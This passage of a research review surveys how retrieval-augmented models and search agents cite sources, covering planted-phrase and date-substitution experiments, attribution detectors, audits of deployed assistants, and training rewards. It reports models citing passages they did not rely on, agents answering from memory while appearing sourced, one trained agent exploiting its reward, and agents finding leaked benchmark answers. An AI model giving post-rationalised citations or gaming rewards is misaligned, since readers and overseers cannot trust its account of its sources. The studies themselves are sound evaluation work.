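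The test also does not show where the answer came from. A model could take the name from a good passage and then choose its citations by searching for matching words, in which case its citations would be unreliable even though it had not answered from memory. In the first version of the study, Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the inserted text does not change how the model produces its answer, and they call for better-controlled experiments.

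### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added such a control. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on about 500 questions from each of four datasets, again with five passages per question. They altered a passage by inserting the four consecutive words from the model's sentence that had the most characters. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence, so an altered passage could gain a citation only by replacing a citation to another passage.

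They then subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the phrase − share citing it without the phrase

When they planted the phrase in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate was zero. Removing the phrase restores the original input exactly, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. The attributable rate was 14.0% (52 of 371 claims) on KILT's version of Natural Questions and 2.9% (25 of 864) on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the web.

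The control made the biggest difference when they planted the phrase in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence. The table compares the percentages from two ways of scoring these runs.

| Dataset | Cited anywhere in the answer, phrase planted | Cited anywhere, nothing planted | Cited for the planted claim, after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84 | 100 | 13.0 |
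| QAMPARI | 79 | 100 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 82 | 100 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 90 | 100 | 10.6 |

Counting a citation anywhere in the answer overstates how often the model follows the planted phrase. By that count, the model cited the passages 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and 100% of the time without it, because the researchers chose passages it already cited. Planting the phrase therefore made a citation less likely. When the scorer counts only citations attached to the planted claim, the model still appears to follow the phrase, but the effect is smaller, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

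This artefact may not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found with the same kind of passage, because they describe counting citations only for the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan, however, object to the earlier study's exclusion of answers without the phrase. The same four words appeared in 60% to 74% of Qwen's answers when nothing was planted, so their appearance does not show that planting had any effect. Counting every run would lower the 57% to 39%.

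The remaining gap between 39% and 14% could come from differences in the models, retrievers and planted phrases. It may also reflect that Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, while Qwen had to choose one passage. Having to choose makes a citation to the altered passage less likely, because the passage that originally supported the claim is still in the input.

Qwen sometimes switched its citation anyway. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then inserted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, right after a mention of the Joker. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

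Khan and Bhuyan offer a competing explanation for such cases. Their prompt tells the model to use only the numbered passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could be following instructions and treating those words as evidence like any others. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It is fairly plausible for the Joker passage, where the planted words follow a mention of the character, but less so when the phrase is planted in a passage from an unrelated question. Planting it there still raised the citation rate by 10.8 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 points on RAGTruth.

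A few matching words can redirect a citation even when a better source is available. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, about one citation in seven could be moved on two of the Wikipedia-based datasets, and one in eleven on the third. They describe roughly one in seven citations on these datasets as unfaithful, but a citation that moves may have been faithful before the researchers altered the passages, and one that doesn't move may still be post-rationalised.

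### Training search agents to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other teams had trained these from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly when the final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the attributable rates, in per cent, for phrases planted in uncited passages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
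|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did clearly better than the model it started from. The only statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it could have missed smaller improvements.

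The result is consistent with the reward, which an agent receives in full for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage. Similarly, KILT gives full marks to an answer that comes from memory if it happens to accompany the right page. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search, but none for its citations.

However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search. This kept the evidence equal but took the agents out of the setting they were trained in. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment also did not include a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

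A reward can include citations directly. *SelfCite* (2025) describes one that compares the probability of a statement when the model has only the cited sentences with its probability when it has everything else:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | all passages without the cited sentences)

Suppose a model did not learn a fact in training and finds it in one sentence. Its statement of that fact might have a probability of 95% with that sentence alone and 5% without it, which gives a reward of 2.94. If the model had already learned the fact, the probabilities might be 97% and 90%, and the same citation would get a reward of 0.07. The reward is higher for citing text that the model needs, but it gives little guidance on facts learned in training, where post-rationalisation is most likely.

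Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training to penalise a model when its citation follows a planted phrase. This would discourage citing by word matching, but it might not stop a model from answering from memory and citing the best available source.

### Changing a date in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested the answers instead of the citations. They used counterfactual substitution, which Longpre and colleagues had applied to short answers, and also examined what happened to the citations. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

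The main test used 800 ASQA questions per model, with five passages per question. In one case, the researchers changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters wrote that Apple had released it on "June 29, 1967" and cited two of the passages. In another, the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages that contradicted its answer.

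| Model | Claims tested | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

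Most claims followed the passages, which agrees with the earlier evidence that models usually accept a passage that contradicts their memory. But the four larger models attached citations about as often when they answered from memory as when they followed the passages, so readers could infer almost nothing about a claim's source from the presence of a citation.

Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with model size. Llama 3.1 relied on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so training also matters. The study did not include models above 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

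The rates also depend on how far the new date is from the original. The main test moved dates by 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the share of claims from memory fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. With changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and judged it wrong, so Abbas and colleagues think the smallest changes come closest to testing where a claim came from.

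The prompt also affected the rate. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

The largest Qwen model often flagged the false dates. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed too high. About a quarter of its answers gave both the false value and the true one, and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the context because they included the passage's value. Excluding them would raise this model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

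Human annotators were less likely to call such answers contextual than the automatic labelling was. Three annotators reviewed 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and the majority agreed with the labels 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label was "context" but the majority chose "memory", mostly for answers in which the model repeated the passage's value but objected to it.

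The results apply mainly to dates and other numbers in fairly short answers. On ELI5, only 132 of 800 answers contained a suitable value, and four of the 89 claims with a clear outcome came from memory. Even on ASQA, the researchers discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the model reported neither value.

### Passage titles that gave away the original value

An earlier version of this experiment produced much higher rates because the software changed the text of each passage but not its title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029 in its text, a model could still take 2016 from the title, and the protocol would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory.

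Abbas and colleagues discovered the problem when human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them because the true value was visible in a title or in the question. Depending on the test, this was the case for 31% to 95% of the claims originally labelled as coming from memory. The researchers then began editing titles as well and excluded questions that contained the value.

| Test | Rate before the correction | Rate after |
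|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| ASQA, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| ASQA, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| ELI5, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| QAMPARI, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16.2% | 2.4% |

Before the correction, the rates for three quite different datasets all fell between 12% and 22%. Abbas and colleagues first took this consistency as a sign of a stable effect. They warn that other substitution experiments could have the same flaw, which would make models appear to rely on memory more than they do.

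### Why support checks miss post-rationalisation

Automatic support checks usually rely on an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Comparing a claim with its cited passage can't show whether the generator used that passage. In ordinary retrieval, the passages often contain facts the generator already learned in training. If it answers from that training and cites a passage with the same fact, the passage still supports the claim, and even a perfect checker should approve the citation.

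Abbas and colleagues tested how well four entailment models could distinguish the memory claims from the context claims. They used AUROC, the same measure as ReDeEP's AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The main checker averaged 0.51 across the six generators, and the other three did little better.

They see this as confirmation that support checks cannot work, but their experiment only partly tests that. After the edits, no passage contained the original value, so a memory claim contradicted the passage it cited, and a careful checker should have noticed. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims and for 96.5% of the context claims with a citation. Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

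The entailment model missed the altered numbers and gave the memory claims slightly higher support scores on average. This failure is therefore partly a weakness of the checker. The argument about ordinary passages does not depend on that weakness, because searching the passage for the claimed number would not help when the passage contains the correct number.

Support checks also give different results for the same citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. On a separate set with human labels, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and caught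 97%.

Goo and colleagues attribute most of the increase to strict checkers rejecting good citations. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless readers know which checker produced it. They recommend calibrating checkers against human labels, which makes assessments of whether a passage supports a claim more reliable but does not show whether the generator used that passage.

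### What ten attribution methods detect

Comparing texts cannot establish where a claim came from, so Abbas and colleagues also tried methods that use the generator's probabilities. They compared ten methods on the same claims. The table gives the average AUROC across the six generators.

| What the method measures | Methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when all passages are removed | Entropy change; Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.79; 0.79 |
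| Change over the whole sentence | ConSens; sentence likelihood | 0.70; 0.67 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | Sufficiency; two leave-one-out scores; necessity | 0.67; 0.61 and 0.62; 0.59 |
| Support or preference between sources | Entailment; TrustMargin | 0.51; 0.46 |

The best methods look only at the token where the model states the disputed value. One calculates the change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

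change = H(next token | question, answer so far) − H(next token | passages, question, answer so far)

where H = −Σ_t p(t) × log p(t). If a model is uncertain about a date without the passages and confident with them, the change is large, which suggests that the date came from the passages. If it is confident either way, the change is small, which suggests memory. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal because most of the other words reveal little about the date's origin.

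Removing individual passages worked less well, partly because several passages can give the same date. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no better than chance. These methods were designed to measure how much a passage contributes to an answer, so the result does not show that they fail at that task.

Even the best methods mostly detect what the model has memorised. Suppose a model has memorised that Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and its passages give the same year. 2007 will be probable even without the passages, and the entropy change will be small, so the score will be the same whether the model copied the year or recalled it.

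The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the value closed-book for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases and answered from memory in only 29. Among the 205 claims whose values it could not produce, six answers were labelled as coming from memory. An answer from memory was therefore more than four times as likely when the model knew the value. For claims the model knew, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65.

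In practice, a detector would also have to find the doubtful value. When Abbas and colleagues made the detector scan every number in an answer, its AUROC on this model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Detectors this weak would wrongly flag many sound citations, because most claims come from the passages. At best, 45 of every 100 flagged claims came from memory, so flagging would do more harm than good if both kinds of error mattered equally. Flagging could still be worthwhile if missing a memory claim were much worse than asking a reader to check a good citation. If it were three times as bad, the 45 correct flags would prevent 135 units of harm and the 55 wrong ones would cause 55.

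### How a model decides to cite

If a model chose its citations by tracking where each fact came from, its internal representation of the answer should strongly affect whether it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), the first detailed study of this process inside a model, found little sign of this. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama 3.1 8B one short document and one question at a time, such as a document with the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and a question about Uganda's capital. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

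They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal vectors from one run into the other. After the model had given its answer, they measured whether it was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence. They scored each copied vector by how much of the original difference it restored:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

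Here each run's value is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the preference for citing.

The early layers appeared to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. Replacing the vector for that word could restore or break the citation, although the question's wording was identical in both runs. Attention heads and feed-forward networks in later layers then passed this signal on. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

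Van Dort and Heuss suggest that name matching may determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Strengthening the components they had identified restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed nine of 13 unwanted ones. Neither change had much effect on the answers.

The evidence for a separate process is incomplete because the experiment did not trace how the model produced its answers. Matching names is also a sensible way to recognise a relevant document, and the irrelevant documents were about different subjects. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that does not mention its capital. Because the model had only one document available, the experiment shows how it decides whether to cite, but not how it chooses between sources.

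That choice can depend on a page's layout. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied 113 pairs of web pages that a GPT-5.4 search agent had found and that had passed a check that both pages supported the same fact. They rewrote one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, without changing its facts, and had the model write its answer again. The version with headings and lists received on average half a citation more per answer. The model was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite that version at all, but this difference could be due to chance.

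When Selvam and Ghosh repeated some runs with identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Tests that sample answers at random therefore need repeated runs as well as a control, or researchers may mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a planted phrase.

### Why the published rates differ

The studies report rates from 1% to 57% because they count different events.

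| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A passage gains a phrase from the answer | A passage gains four words from the answer | The passages give a false value |
| What counts | The model cites that passage for the phrase | The model cites that passage for the claim | The model keeps the original value |
| Which cases count | Answers that repeat the phrase | All claims in the test | Claims with one of the two values |
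| Main result | 57% for relevant, uncited passages | 14.0% on Natural Questions, 2.9% on RAGTruth | 1.2% to 15.7%, depending on the model |

The 57% and 14% figures measure how readily a model cites a passage because of matching words. They include cases where the model may have taken its answer from a good passage and then cited a worse one. The 1.2% to 15.7% range measures how often a model keeps its answer when the passages contradict it, whichever passage it cites.

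Abbas and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to the different procedures and partly to the adversarial design behind Wallat and colleagues' 57%. They also point to the unedited titles that had inflated their own early results. Correcting for those titles explains why their rates fell, but it cannot explain the earlier 57%, because Wallat and colleagues added phrases and did not replace any values.

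For dates and other numbers, a rough estimate from their data is that about 8% to 15% of the tested claims from the four larger models had a citation but were not determined by the passages. This is the share of memory claims multiplied by the share of those with citations. The estimate would be lower if the dates had been changed by less. It also counts a model as not using a passage if the model read the false date and rejected it.

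## Audits of deployed search assistants and search agents

Outsiders usually can't change the pages that a search assistant reads, so most audits of these products measure whether the cited pages support the assistant's statements. An unsupported citation is a failure whatever its cause, but even when a page supports a statement, the model may not have used that page to produce it.

### Support for claims in news answers and research reports

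In the first large audit of this kind, Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that generative search engines wrote.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, later worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' answers to news questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

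DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions). Another 2025 summary, by the EBU, adds that 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

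These ratings are weak evidence of where the answers came from. An outdated claim could come from a model's training or from an old web page, and an assistant that gives no source may still have used one. The figures also describe assistants from 2025, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July 2026.

Deep-research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations, but the cited sources also support only some of the statements in these reports. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the output of such agents and of generative search engines into statements and compared them with the listed sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

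Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models in their own research agent rather than in the companies' products. They fetched every cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence that cited it. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

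| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

These citations nearly always link to a real page, usually on the right subject, but for most of these models the page supports the stated facts only about half the time.

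The scoring may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not intended to support. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. They describe 130 queries, but the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the main results come from about 30 queries.

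They also varied how much the agent could search. When they raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Link quality and topical relevance did not decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. An agent that reads more pages has more chances to cite the wrong one for a fact it did retrieve. Their test can't distinguish this error from a claim that the model made from memory.

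### Citations to pages that never existed

An audit can sometimes show that a cited page never existed, so the model could not have used it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems. They looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, but a real page that vanished before the archive copied it would also count as invented.

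In the study, 10.7% of the links from the two deep-research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% of those from eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for the difference because it supplied almost three quarters of the deep-research links, and 13.3% of its links were invented. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than that of the ordinary search models.

The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test, with questions written by experts, dead links made up 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. These figures include both invented pages and real pages that had gone offline.

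An invented URL does not prove that the claim came from memory, since the model may have read a real page and garbled its URL. A working link does not prove that the claim came from a retrieved page, either. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%. But Gemini used the tool only after it had written its answer, so any replacement page it found then could not have been the source of the claim.

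### Pages fetched and pages cited

Some services return a log of the pages found in a search, which auditors can compare with the answer's citations. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users put a question to two models at once and compare the replies. The table groups the models by company (Sonar is Perplexity's). The fourth row can be derived from the study's counts because the study accepted a citation only if its page was in the log.

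| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| No citations, among answers with pages in the log | 2% | 88% | 9% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

If the logs are complete, about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers and a third of Gemini's were closed-book, although search was switched on. Complete logs are stronger evidence of an answer's origin than any support check. Answering without search isn't always a fault, because users also asked for things like creative writing, which may not need it.

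However, the logs are probably incomplete, since about 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's log mostly lists the pages the answer cites, which would explain why the two medians are the same. They also counted only citations in the text of an answer, so these figures exclude any sources that a product displays separately.

A page's presence in the log doesn't show that it affected the answer, though Strauss and colleagues treat every logged page as content that the model consumed and describe the uncited pages as a form of exploitation. An assistant that receives ten pages and uses five should cite five, and Sonar's medians are consistent with that behavior.

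### Agents that search for what they already suspect

Researchers can examine search agents more closely, because many tests use open systems that record every step. An agent chooses its own queries, so one that already has a tentative answer can search for text that confirms it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests six recent models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Each model answered between 20% and 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 did best, with 44.5%.

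The researchers then had the agents search a fixed document collection with all support for the right answer removed. The average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and search without direction when they find no confirmation.

The drop is also evidence that the agents did not answer from memory alone, since an agent that ignored its search results would have kept its closed-book score. Unhelpful documents led the agents to abandon answers they could otherwise have given, much as instruction-tuned models often stopped answering familiar questions when their passages were irrelevant. With ordinary web search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, so finding the right pages evidently affects the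 result a great deal. Confirming a guess also counts as use if the agent would have given a different answer without the confirmation.

The search records support the idea that agents often start from their own guesses. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning instead of in a retrieved document. Some of this information may have been sensibly inferred from earlier results rather than guessed.

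When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This measure would miss a document that influenced the model without being mentioned. An agent may also retrieve the same evidence several times but need it only once.

Some researchers now choose models that can answer fewer test questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compares ways of dividing a search between agents, with one fixed model writing the final answer. DeepSeek answered 36.7% of the 3,869 test questions correctly without retrieval, so the researchers used Qwen3-32B, which got 18.6% right. This choice reduces the influence of memory on the results but doesn't remove it.

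### Benchmark answers found online

An agent can also do well on a benchmark by finding the answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) studied this mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. Many of the questions come from real examinations, which students and test-preparation sites have copied onto the web.

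The problem was worst for MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian medical entrance exams. For 24% of the questions, the agent opened a page that contained both the question and its answer. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. The effect is more direct in its intermediate answers, which were correct 19% of the time at the step where the answer turned up and 79% of the time at the next step. This jump is good evidence that the agent used what it had found, though it is somewhat exaggerated because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no answer as wrong.

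Leaked answers probably explain only a small part of the gain from search on MedMCQA. Search raised the agent's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and it did nearly as well on the questions for which Wang and colleagues detected no leak. They estimate that leaks inflated accuracy by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points.

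Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, using 100 items from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so for most items either the pages or the model's own knowledge would have been enough. The researchers could see only the product's answers, its summaries and the addresses of the pages it visited, so they could not follow its reasoning as they had with Tongyi DeepResearch.

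When an agent finds a page that gives away the answer to a benchmark question, it uses the passage, but its score no longer reflects the research the question was meant to require. Parametric memory distorts a benchmark in the opposite way, because the model can answer without using the passage.

### Rewarding agents for using what they retrieve

Training may partly explain why agents neglect their search results. Developers often reward a search agent only for a correct final answer, and this training did not clearly improve citations when researchers gave several agents fixed passages.

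Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked at the reasoning that three of these agents wrote between searches. They asked three questions about each run:

- Does the search query follow from the reasoning before it?
- Does the reasoning after a search draw on the retrieved documents?
- Does the final answer follow from the last piece of reasoning?

The agents mostly did worst on the second question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged. The scores below are percentages for models with 7 billion parameters.

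| Agent | Natural Questions: exact match | Natural Questions: reasoning draws on documents | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: reasoning draws on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 43.3 | 56.4 |
| ReSearch | 39.6 | 70.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 |
| DeSA | 46.8 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 16.0 |

DeSA answers almost as accurately as Search-R1, but its reasoning reflects the retrieved documents far less often. An agent can score low on this measure and still use the documents, because it may not write about them. Another version of Search-R1 scored only 24.1% on Natural Questions, and when Zhou and colleagues read its output, they found that it often went straight to the next query without discussing what it had retrieved. An agent can also score high without using the documents, by summarising them accurately and then giving an answer it already had in memory.

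Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with VERITAS, a method that adds a reward for reasoning that draws on the documents. Since asking Claude to judge every step would have been too expensive, they trained a smaller model to imitate its judgments. Its verdicts matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. They gave the agent only the accuracy reward during its first pass through the training data, then gradually increased the new reward. They also tried applying both rewards from the start. The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets, in per cent.

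| Training | Exact match | Reasoning draws on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Both rewards, the second phased in | 44.7 | 69.7 |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |

The phased version improved on both measures. The results on individual datasets only partly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers. On Natural Questions, the reasoning score rose by 17 points and exact match by 0.4. On 2Wiki, whose questions need several facts, exact match rose by four points while the reasoning score hardly changed. The version with the highest reasoning score was the less accurate of the two, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the agent learning to exploit the reward.

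The same small judge supplied the reward and produced these reasoning scores, so part of the gain may come from writing in a way that this judge scores highly. A test with altered documents would show whether the trained agent's answers depend more on what it retrieves.

### What fuller access would allow

Complete logs would let auditors rule out some explanations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used such logs from three open deep-research systems, in which several models pass notes to one another. They compared sampled sentences with everything the model writing them had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that model's errors were claims its input did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping the source of a fact.

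Auditors can use this to identify claims that did not come from the passages. If a fact appears nowhere in a model's complete input, the model must have supplied it from memory or made it up. But a fact in the input could also be in the model's memory, so a match does not show that the model took the fact from the input. The labels are also imperfect, since the automatic judge agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

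Logs can still help with repairs. When Hirsch and colleagues told the last model to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of another model's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

Several groups have asked companies for more openness. Strauss and colleagues want a standard record of each search that covers the query, the pages retrieved, their ranking and the final citations, and they say existing software can already produce one. The EBU and BBC ask developers to publish their own results regularly for each language and market. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link each key claim to specific evidence because a record of actions is not enough. Such links would make it easier to check whether the evidence supports a claim, but would not rule out post-rationalisation.

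Selvam and Ghosh show that even complete logs are a poor substitute for rerunning a system with altered pages. In their logs of a GPT-5.4 search agent, the model cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list and 43% of those in fifth place. Most of this gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh replayed the same searches and swapped only the order of two pages that supported the same fact, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by just 7.9 percentage points, and a further test found no effect.

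Selvam and Ghosh could do this because they ran the search tool themselves and saved everything it returned. Their results concern which source gets credit, not which one the model relied on. An auditor could test reliance with the same kind of replay by removing or altering a cited page. The companies behind consumer search products would have to run such tests themselves or let auditors replay searches.

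## Benchmarks since KILT and whether they detect unused passages

A system can earn a high KILT score without using the pages it lists, because the score does not measure whether the answer depends on them. Some later benchmarks check answers against the retrieved passages. Others use questions about facts too recent to be in a model's training data, or a fixed document collection so that researchers can change what a model retrieves. Systems that don't use their passages can still do well on some of these tests.

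### Citation scoring in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark with 1,000 questions each from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI (whose answers are lists). The system retrieves 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites passages for each sentence. ALCE scores correctness separately from citations, which an entailment model checks in two ways:

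- Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A sentence without citations scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that count as relevant. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if the passage does not support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support it without that passage.

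Suppose a system retrieves three passages. Passage A gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres, B gives its opening year as 1889, and C lists nearby hotels. The system writes "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall and opened in 1889" and cites all three passages. It then writes "Painters recoat it about every seven years" and cites B and C.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Supports the sentence alone | Other citations suffice without it | Score |
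|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height and opening | A | No | No | 1 |
| Height and opening | B | No | No | 1 |
| Height and opening | C | No | Yes | 0 |
| Painting | B | No | No | 0 (sentence unsupported) |
| Painting | C | No | No | 0 (sentence unsupported) |

The cited passages fully support one of the two sentences, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the five citations count, so precision is 40%. The scores would be the same if the model had written the first sentence from memory.

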